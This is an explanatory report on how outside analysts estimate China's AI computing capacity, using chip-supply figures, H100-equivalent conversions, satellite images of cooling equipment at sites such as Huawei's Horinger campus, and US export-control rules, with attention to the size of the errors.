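# Observing AI Data-Center Construction in China and Other Restricted Countries from Outside

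## What outsiders are trying to measure, and why

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house thousands of specialized chips, along with the power supply and cooling they need. AI companies use these chips to train models and run them for customers, so the stock of working chips available to a country's companies limits how much training and running they can do. Researchers, journalists and governments outside China want to know how large the Chinese stock is and how fast it is growing, but nobody has a firm answer. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip available to Chinese companies. It puts the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 90% confidence in a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes about a million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

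### From a building site to a working chip

A national total of this kind comes mostly from sales and production figures, which do not show where the chips went. To find out, an observer has to answer six questions about each site.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | How the answer goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | News reports, investment approvals, satellite images | The project never gets past the announcement |
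| Are the buildings complete? | Satellite images, local notices of completion | A complete shell stands empty |
| How much power can they use? | Cooling equipment, substations, company statements | The observer misjudges the cooling equipment |
| Which chips are inside? | Tenders, company statements, chip-supply estimates | The observer assumes the wrong chip |
| Are the chips running? | Electricity use, moving fans, occupancy rates | Active cooling does not show how hard the chips work |
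| For whom? | Leases, company filings, press reports | The landlord is not the user |

An answer to one question rarely settles the next. In August 2026 the Chinese energy company Envision completed a 120,000-square-meter facility in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. According to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), the company says the building can run 1 million AI chips. That figure is the building's capacity, and it doesn't show how many chips Envision or its tenants have installed.

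Outsiders can also get the answers out of order. In the same article, sources said that the AI company DeepSeek had discussed a data center in Ulanqab but had not committed to anything. A month later, Bloomberg reported a plan for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). If the report is right, outsiders knew which chips the site would use, and who would use them, before they could confirm that a building existed.

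Who uses a data center is often the hardest question to answer, because one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent them. Chindata, a data-center landlord, earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. The same problem exists in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's public database of large AI data centers, says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal its users, since rental deals are often secret.

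### Units

IT power is the electric power that a data center's servers and network equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). Cooling, power conversion and lighting come on top of it, and the sum is total facility power. The ratio of the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Epoch AI's database lists 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power for 99 data centers, a combined PUE of 1.30. When Epoch AI lacks better evidence about a site, it assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. A 100 MW grid connection therefore supports about 83 MW of servers at a PUE of 1.2 and 71 MW at 1.4.

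These are peak values. Most published PUE figures are averages over a period and run slightly lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The average draw of these sites is also typically only 60 to 80% of their capacity. If electricity records show that a site drew 70 MW on average, an observer can therefore conclude only that its capacity is between about 88 and 117 MW.

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to measure computing power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). They take a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divide it by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15, and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, the reduced-speed chip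 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. These come to only 224,000 H100e.

The H20 also shows that H100e is a better guide to a chip's performance in training than in running finished models. Nvidia gave the H20 a fast connection to its memory, which matters a great deal for running models, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at that job.

Chinese announcements tend to give computing capacity in petaflops (10^15 operations per second) or exaflops (1,000 petaflops). These figures mean little without the number format, because chips process shorter numbers faster. An H100 manages 1.979 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, puts Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 but gives no format. That equals about 183,000 H100e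 if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or about 367,000 if it refers to 16-bit operations. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the national goal for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 300,000 petaflops, in 32-bit format. Until someone establishes the format of Inner Mongolia's figure, comparing the two can't show whether the region has overtaken the target for the whole country.

### One site worked through

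Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Inner Mongolia's capital Hohhot, shows how these estimates build on one another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that land clearing began in October 2023 and that the first building was structurally complete by February 2025. Satellite images show its cooling fans turning that June. By August 2026, three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that they hold Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that 76% of the rack space is in use, and estimates their computing capacity at 81,000 H100e. It names Huawei as the owner of the chips, but this does not establish who uses them.

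Each step adds its own error. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The choice of chip can matter more. The three working buildings provide about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI expects a further building to use the newer Ascend 950DT, and its projections imply about 270 H100e per megawatt there. An observer who knew a building's power capacity but assumed the wrong chip could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of about 1.7.

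Finally, the reported occupancy rate covers the whole Horinger district. If Huawei's own racks were full, the true figure would be 1.3 times as high.

These factors multiply, so if all three errors go in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 × 1.7 × 1.3, or about 3.1. Independent errors partly cancel, and the usual rule for combining them (add the squares of their logarithms, take the square root, and convert back) gives a factor of about 2, or a range from roughly 41,000 to 160,000 H100e. This illustration is probably too pessimistic for Horinger, where Epoch AI has some grounds for its assumption about the chips. Adding up many sites reduces the effect of errors specific to each site, but not of errors they share, such as a wrong speed for the 910C.

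Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. An error of a factor of three in either direction would still leave Horinger much smaller.

### The Chinese build-out

Much of the construction follows Eastern Data, Western Computing, a state program that began in 2021 and steers data centers toward eight hub regions. Four of them contain the big cities where most customers are: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta around Guangzhou, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, are inland. Moving data centers there reduces the load on city grids, a benefit Columbia Business School highlights.

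The program did not begin as an AI program, and a large building in a hub may have little to do with AI. Apple, which stores its Chinese users' data in Guizhou, and several national banks were among the early arrivals. Hanso's figures for 2023 show 633 large data centers in the country, compared with 60 "intelligent computing centers", the official term for sites built around AI chips. Projects are also announced before construction begins. Sinocities found that the projects announced for the hubs already added up to almost 75% of a planned 400 billion yuan (about $55 billion), although construction had not started on some of them.

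The recent reports show the fastest growth in Inner Mongolia. Xinhua reports that capacity there nearly quadrupled in less than two years. It attributes the growth to cheap wind and solar power (from about 0.35 yuan, or 5 US cents, per kilowatt-hour), a climate cool enough to cool servers with outside air for almost ten months of the year, and a network delay to Beijing of under 5 milliseconds. In one development zone in Ulanqab, an official counted 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 construction workers.

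Several kinds of organizations build data centers in China, and each leaves different records for outsiders to follow. Cloud companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei build for themselves and their customers. The state telecom operators started early. China Telecom began work at Horinger in 2011, and China Mobile and China Unicom have since built in several hubs. Landlords such as GDS, Chindata and VNET construct buildings and rent out the space. Local governments plan the districts, help develop the power supply and sometimes become partners. For example, Zhangjiakou's municipal investment company signed a ten-year cooperation agreement with Chindata in 2022.

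### Export controls in late 2026

The count matters most to people who make or judge US export controls. The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the limits a year later, and partly loosened them in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department decides case by case on exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The speed limit for these chips is roughly 1.3 H100e each, with a separate limit on memory bandwidth. A product's shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. The bureau applies a presumption of denial to stronger chips and to sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

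By May 11, 2026, the department had approved 879,868 such chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to congressional figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Approval does not mean the chips were delivered. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them.

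Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in third countries, which the older rules on physical exports did not prevent. A rule of November 16, 2026 addresses this by requiring overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries to identify their end users, and by imposing additional licensing on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the new licenses (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

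Congress may go further. In early December, it was close to adding three more measures to the annual defense bill. Beijing had already denounced them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the measures, which is not yet law, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

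How much these quantities matter depends on what China already has. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the approved chips would come to at least 880,000 H100e if Nvidia and AMD delivered them all. That is nearly a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate of the computing power China can use, and almost half of its lower bound. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) argues that the controls keep China's total well below what US companies have. Both arguments rely on estimates of Chinese capacity, so errors in those estimates would weaken either one.

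### Who does the observing

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed site-by-site record. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. News organizations supply many of the first leads, but their reports typically rely on sources that outsiders cannot check, as Bloomberg's reporting on DeepSeek does.

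Think tanks and research firms tend to estimate totals. Goujon and colleagues at the Rhodium Group add up data-center capacity and capital spending company by company. Commercial analysts sell similar estimates. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's shipments of Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis also has a data-center model that uses satellite images, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that only paying clients can see it.

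Governments can get information that none of these groups can. Under the January rule, license applicants must list remote users in China and several other countries, so the Commerce Department receives some direct evidence of who uses the chips. Intelligence agencies have other ways to collect information but publish very little. ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government keeps a credible estimate in secret.

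## What satellite images show of Chinese data centers

Satellite operators can photograph a building site in China without permission, regardless of what a company or local government publishes. But the images show only the outside of a data center, such as roofs, fans, power lines and sometimes parked cars, so analysts have to infer the rest.

### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI gets most of its leads on data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and turns to satellite images once it has an approximate location. In one American case, it read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

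A lead that names a county can be enough to find a data center, but one that names only a country probably isn't. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic. In China, street maps on global platforms also often don't line up with satellite images, so an address may not lead straight to a building.

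Cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually extends outside, as rectangular units with fans on top, either on the roof or around the building. The backup generators, normally diesel, stand in rows along the walls. Analysts can tell them from the cooling units because they are narrow boxes without fans. The substation, which receives power from the grid, is typically an open gray lot full of transformers, metal frames and cables in the United States. In China, as Epoch AI notes, operators often enclose it in a building, so from above it looks like another rectangular roof with cables coming out.

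None of these features is proof by itself. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve someone else, and a large hall with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

How much an analyst can see depends on the resolution of the image, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers.

| What the analyst wants to see | Resolution needed | Where such images come from |
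|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, new buildings | About 10 m | Sentinel-2, a European satellite program with free and frequent images |
| Data halls, generators, substations, large fans on cooling towers | 50 cm or finer | Commercial vendors, some of Google Earth |
| Small fans on air-cooled chillers | 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial images |
| Heat from roofs and cooling equipment | About 3.5 m, in thermal infrared | HotSat-2, a satellite that the company SatVu launched in March 2026 |

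A cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across fills only about half the width of a Sentinel-2 pixel but spans about 18 pixels in an image with 30 cm resolution. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can spoil it. That probably helps explain why Epoch AI has so few of these images for each Chinese site: seven for Huawei's campus at Horinger, four for VNET's in Ulanqab and two for Alibaba's in Zhangbei.

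Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They attribute this to cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a cooling tower makes it stand out because very few commercial buildings of that size have one. A 1 MW data center can use the kind of chiller found on a hospital or a supermarket. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, in which an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below.

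It is also easier to recognize a data center than to tell whether it was built for AI. Most of the world's data-center power served other purposes when Scher and Thiergart (2025) wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought that heavier cooling might reveal an AI site, but that a government could hide the difference fairly easily. Epoch AI relies on this difference in cooling at Horinger, where construction has been in plain view. Of the three zones that Huawei cleared there, the west and south later received enough cooling for AI chips and the north did not, so Epoch AI's timeline includes only buildings in the west and south.

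### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so the cooling equipment must be able to remove heat about as fast as the servers use power. Epoch AI therefore estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment.

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has a few large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils filled with refrigerant and has many small fans. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's floor space.

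The next step is to convert these measurements into cooling capacity. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical relationship between their visible features and their capacity, with separate models for chillers and cooling towers. This gives a capacity per unit, in megawatts of heat. From there:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

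Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so it needs somewhat more capacity than the servers alone would require. Epoch AI starts from default peak PUE values of 1.2 and 1.4. Air-cooled sites tend to need a higher value because air removes heat less efficiently than evaporating water does.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a rare chance to check the result. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists their capacity too, as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which equals 4.396 kW of heat:

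144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 211.7 MW

The model was off by less than 1%.

This confirms the cooling capacity, but the permit's water flow isn't enough to determine the IT power. Epoch AI says only that cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so the cooling overhead lies between 1.0 and the peak PUE. If the peak PUE is 1.2, the building could have 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Further documents can narrow such a range, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among the evidence for the whole site, which it puts at 237 MW.

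Analysts can rarely use regulatory filings to estimate the power of data centers in China. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments post the applications online. These list the number and size of the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Epoch AI mentions no regulatory filings in its summaries of the power evidence for Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab. For Horinger, it uses a local government's notice that one building had passed a completion step, but only to date the building.

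### How far off the estimates can be

With Epoch AI's 80% margin of a factor of 1.4, Horinger's 170 MW could be anywhere from about 120 to 240 MW.

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. At the two sites where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. At other sites it could only compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

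These checks probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because Epoch AI used reference data to tune it after finding larger errors at first. Both sites that Epoch AI works through in detail, Omaha and Abilene, are in the United States. If Chinese cooling equipment differs systematically from the products in Epoch AI's collection, the estimates for Chinese sites will tend to err in the same direction, so the errors will not cancel out when many sites are added together.

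Power estimates are uncertain even for well-documented sites. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for each building at Abilene, based on evidence including the substations, the cooling, the gas turbines and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists says Epoch AI's calculations gave a wider range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

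The most dramatic mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. The error was easy to notice because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size, and Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. If the same confusion had inflated the estimate by only 50%, the result might have looked plausible, and at a Chinese site there might be no permit to check it against.

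Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans on the outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. For now, though, any count that starts from cooling equipment could miss a Chinese data center with a similar design.

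### Huawei Horinger

Of the three Chinese sites, Huawei's campus has the best visual record. The table separates what Epoch AI saw from what it concluded.

| Date | What the images show | What Epoch AI concludes | Running total of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 still without several cooling towers; shells of Buildings 2 and 5 | Nothing is operating yet | 0 MW |
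| June 2025 | Colored motion artifacts on some of Building 1's fans | Building 1 is operating | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Water vapor above some of Building 1's towers; no vapor and a crane at Building 4 | Building 1 is still operating; Building 4 is not yet at full capacity | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Motion artifacts and parked cars at Building 4 | Building 4 is operating | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Motion artifacts at Building 5; Building 6 under construction | Building 5 is operating | 170 MW |
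| Late December 2026 | No image yet | Building 2 will be operating | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | No image yet | Building 6 will be operating | 351 MW |

The motion artifacts appear because many satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart. A turning fan blade is in a slightly different place in each color, so it leaves a colored smear that a stationary fan does not.

Turning fans show that the cooling is on, but this could also happen during a test, and Epoch AI doesn't treat them as enough to count a building. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, which covers an American site, records 0 MW even though it notes the same colors on a small number of fans at one building. Construction there was still in its final phase, whereas the buildings Epoch AI counted at Horinger were structurally complete. The distinction involves some judgment, since Epoch AI reports motion on only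 "some" of the fans at Horinger too.

Vapor is a useful sign mainly in cold weather, when moist air from a cooling tower condenses into a visible cloud, so its absence on a warm day would mean little. On one day in March 2026, there was vapor above Building 1 and none above Building 4, and this contrast is better evidence than either observation alone. Parked cars are the weakest of these signs, and the Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles to show only that staff are probably on site.

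The table gives the date of each image, and the servers may have started earlier. Epoch AI saw Building 5 almost complete on May 12 and operating on August 18, so it could have started up to 14 weeks before the recorded date. Epoch AI also adds power one whole building at a time. It added about 83 MW for Building 5, but seeing some of the building's fans moving does not prove that Huawei had filled every rack.

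The last two rows are forecasts. For Building 2, Epoch AI took the local completion notice from September, assumed it meant structural completion, and allowed three more months to install the servers. For Building 6, it averaged two construction times: about two years from shell to operation for the earlier buildings at Horinger, and an estimated 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. One report suggests the Horinger campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings. Nobody has confirmed this, and as of August, Huawei had not started on Building 3.

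### Alibaba Zhangbei

Alibaba's site is in Zhangbei, a county in Hebei province. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists it as operational with 169 MW of IT power, but much of this is inferred.

Groundwork was visible around Buildings 1 to 4 in May 2024. By September 2025, transmission lines ran to a large substation, and Buildings 1 to 3 appeared to have a full set of new chillers. Because these three buildings had power and cooling, Epoch AI concluded that they were probably running and counted 85 MW, though it reported no turning fans.

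In the next sharp image, from late December, Buildings 4 to 6 seemed to have all their chillers too, but there was snow in some of the fan openings on Buildings 4 and 5. A working chiller blows out warm air that would have melted the snow, so Epoch AI inferred that these chillers were off and that others, without snow, were on. This is the closest thing to a direct sign of operation at Zhangbei. The servers under the snowy chillers may still have been running, since a data center relies less on its cooling equipment in a northern Chinese winter and may leave some units off.

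Epoch AI's timeline then lists all three of these buildings as operating on January 3, 2026, eleven days after the entry about the snow, and doubles the site's IT power from 85 to 169 MW. This is a reasonable guess because nearly all the equipment was in place. But the entry lists no later sharp image, even though Epoch AI updated it in July, so half of the site's listed capacity is an expectation that nobody has checked with satellite images.

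The entry also lists the cooling type as unknown, although the dated notes call the units chillers. Given the Fairwater mistake, this inconsistency is a reason for some extra caution about the power figure.

### VNET in Ulanqab

VNET's Bayin campus has the most power of the three, but the evidence that it is running is the weakest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* counts four buildings with 221 MW of IT power as operational.

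Land clearing began in March 2024, when VNET announced an agreement with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings. By February 2025, five buildings were under construction, with chillers in place but no finished roofs. Building 1 was structurally complete in April, Buildings 2 and 5 in August, and Building 4 in September. Epoch AI counted each building as operational three months later, to allow time for fitting out the interior. The operational total rose to 38 MW in July, 171 MW in November and 221 MW in December. An entry for March 2026 describes four operational buildings in the satellite images but mentions no turning fans, vapor or other sign that they were in use.

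If the work inside took six months instead of the assumed three, VNET would have had 38 MW in operation on December 1, 2025, not 221 MW. By the end of March 2026, the two assumptions would give the same total again. An error in this assumption therefore distorts estimates of how fast China is building much more than estimates of its eventual capacity, provided that servers did arrive.

Building 4 at Horinger is a reason to doubt that the three-month interval is so regular. It lacked only some cooling towers in February 2025, and workers had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it by June, but Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May 2026. An analyst with fewer images could easily have started counting too early, although the interval starts only once the last towers are in place.

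The order of work can also mislead observers. The Federation of American Scientists describes a sequence in which builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel frame, and add the roof and outer walls before they install cooling equipment. At VNET's campus, the chillers went in before the roofs, so a full row of chillers did not mean that a building was almost ready.

In May 2026, Building 9 had all its chillers in place and was missing only its roof. Epoch AI says it should be operational by the end of the year, based on the earlier buildings. But those buildings each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation, and Building 9 and its neighbors have taken longer. VNET cleared the ground for them in late 2024 and had not finished any of them by mid-2026. Epoch AI expects the whole nine-building section to reach full operation, at 700 MW, only in late 2027 or early 2028.

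Epoch AI labels all three sites "operational", and they total 560 MW of IT power. Only the 170 MW at Horinger (30%) is in buildings where Epoch AI reports having seen the fans turning.

### The dispute over counting from space

In late 2024, before most of these images existed, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from images how many chips a data center holds, what type they are, or how much power it uses.

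According to the Federation's report, satellite images cannot show chips, but they still provide an independent check on construction and allow broad estimates of capacity. The report supports the claim about construction well with the example of a data center in the United Arab Emirates, where images did not confirm the progress its owner had announced. For capacity, the report relies on Epoch AI's method. The report's author had helped with Epoch AI's image analysis, so its support for the method is not independent.

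Nothing in the images of the three Chinese sites identifies the chips, so Heim and Pilz appear to be right on this point. Epoch AI takes the chip types from other evidence. Images taken during construction might help a little with estimating the number of chips. The Federation notes that before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to see how many rows of racks the builder has planned for.

The number and size of the fans indicate how much power a site could use, and Epoch AI's checks suggest that its estimates of this capacity are accurate enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one. The power a site consumes on a given day is harder to estimate because it depends on how hard the equipment is working, and an ordinary image does not show fan speed. Heim and Pilz's objection therefore still holds for consumption, but it is too pessimistic about capacity.

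Thermal satellite images might help show whether a Chinese data center is running. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones for this purpose, but drones, unlike satellites, need access to the airspace, which China can refuse. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image published by SatVu, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, that shows where heat escapes from a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A similar image of VNET's campus could show whether its four finished buildings give off heat. It would not show what the machines inside were computing, since a Bitcoin mine and an AI data center that draw the same power give off about the same amount of heat.

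## Estimating which chips are inside, and how many

How much computing a megawatt of servers can do depends heavily on their chips. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 169 MW of IT power and Huawei's Horinger campus at 170 MW, but it estimates 32,000 H100 equivalents at Zhangbei and 81,000 at Horinger. The difference comes from the chips Epoch AI assumes are inside, not from anything in the satellite images.

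### From megawatts to chips

The analyst starts with IT power, usually estimated from the cooling equipment, and a best guess at the chip. Epoch AI then uses two formulas:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI works out the server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system. The estimates for Huawei's chips therefore assume that Huawei's servers have about the same overhead as Nvidia's.

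That assumption may not matter much. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents an older database, uses a factor of 1.82 from a different Nvidia server, which is less than 5% higher. The chip's rated power is a bigger problem. Epoch AI couldn't find a rating for some Chinese chips, and even for the Ascend 910C the figures don't quite match. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists it at 700 watts, or about 1.2 kW with the 1.74 overhead, while Epoch AI's published results imply roughly 1.5 kW per chip at Horinger. A 170 MW site would hold about 140,000 chips at 1.2 kW each, or 113,000 at 1.5 kW.

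### Same power, different chips

Epoch AI assumes that Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20. Its entry gives no chip count, but the count follows from the other figures. The site's estimated capacity is 6.31 × 10^19 operations per second, and an H20 manages about 2.96 × 10^14, or 0.15 H100e. That makes 213,000 chips, each with 0.79 kW of IT power. In the forward direction:

169 MW ÷ 0.793 kW ≈ 213,000 chips

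213,000 chips × 0.15 H100e ≈ 32,000 H100e

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are running at Horinger. At 0.76 H100 equivalents each, the 910Cs supply nearly all of the site's 81,000 H100 equivalents.

| Site | IT power | Assumed chip | Number of chips | IT power per chip | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
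|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | H20 | 213,000 | 0.79 kW | 32,000 H100e | 189 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 910C, some 910B | 113,000 | 1.5 kW | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | 910C | 162,000 | 1.4 kW | 123,000 H100e | 557 |

(The chip count for VNET is also worked back from its H100e.)

An H20 needs about half as much power as a 910C but does only a fifth as many operations per second. For running finished models, the ranking of the two sites could reverse. If an H20 does that job as well as an H100, Zhangbei's 213,000 chips would be more useful than Horinger's 113,000.

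Now suppose an analyst finds a Chinese data center with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and has no idea which chips it uses. With H20s, it would hold about 32,000 H100e, and with Horinger's mix about 81,000. The power estimate may also be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction:

32,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 23,000 H100e

81,000 × 1.4 ≈ 113,000 H100e

Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger, where they have good reason to expect Ascend chips, runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, but the true figure could be higher. If the site were full of Nvidia's B200s, which Epoch AI rates at 2.5 H100e and about 1,000 watts each, it would reach roughly 240,000 H100e. This is unlikely, because the US has not allowed sales of the B200 to China, and filling the site would take more than three-quarters of the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks smugglers brought into the country in 2025.

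### How analysts infer the chip

When nobody has disclosed which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI infers them from who owns it, when it started operating, and which chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses the B200.

This works well for Horinger. Huawei makes its own chips, and its documents mention "hypernode" servers, which it designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye took estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, assumed four months between sale and installation, and arrived at a mix of 910Bs and 910Cs for the first building and only 910Cs for the later ones. They checked the result against supply. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used 11% of them, which is plausible for the company's flagship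 site.

The evidence for Zhangbei is less convincing, especially for the half of the site that Epoch AI counts from January 2026. Chips for those buildings would normally have been bought in the autumn of 2025, but Epoch AI's sales timeline shows H20 sales to China ending in April 2025. Alibaba may have had H20s in storage, or Nvidia may have delivered more after July 2025, when it said it would get licenses to resume sales. If neither happened, the buildings hold other chips. With 910Cs, they would provide at least 40,000 H100e instead of 16,000.

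Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus but marks both as speculative. If the site had H20s rather than Huawei 910Cs, its computing capacity would be about 42,000 H100e, a third of the published 123,000. The supply check is also less reassuring than at Horinger. Epoch AI counts four of the campus's buildings as operational by December 2025. Assuming a four-month lag between shipment and operation, the 162,000 chips would have left Huawei by August. If Huawei's 910C sales were spread evenly over 2025, they would be more than a third of all the 910Cs it had sold by then. One customer may have received that many, but it's equally plausible that some of the racks were empty or held other chips.

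### The occupancy discount

Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling equipment that four finished buildings at Horinger can support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI projects in its database only 216 MW from the same buildings once the last one opens in December. That is 76% of the cooling-based estimate, which matches the reported rack occupancy rate for the Horinger district. Epoch AI therefore appears to have already discounted its power figures for empty racks, so the 170 MW for the three running buildings covers only the occupied racks. With every rack occupied, those three buildings could support about 224 MW.

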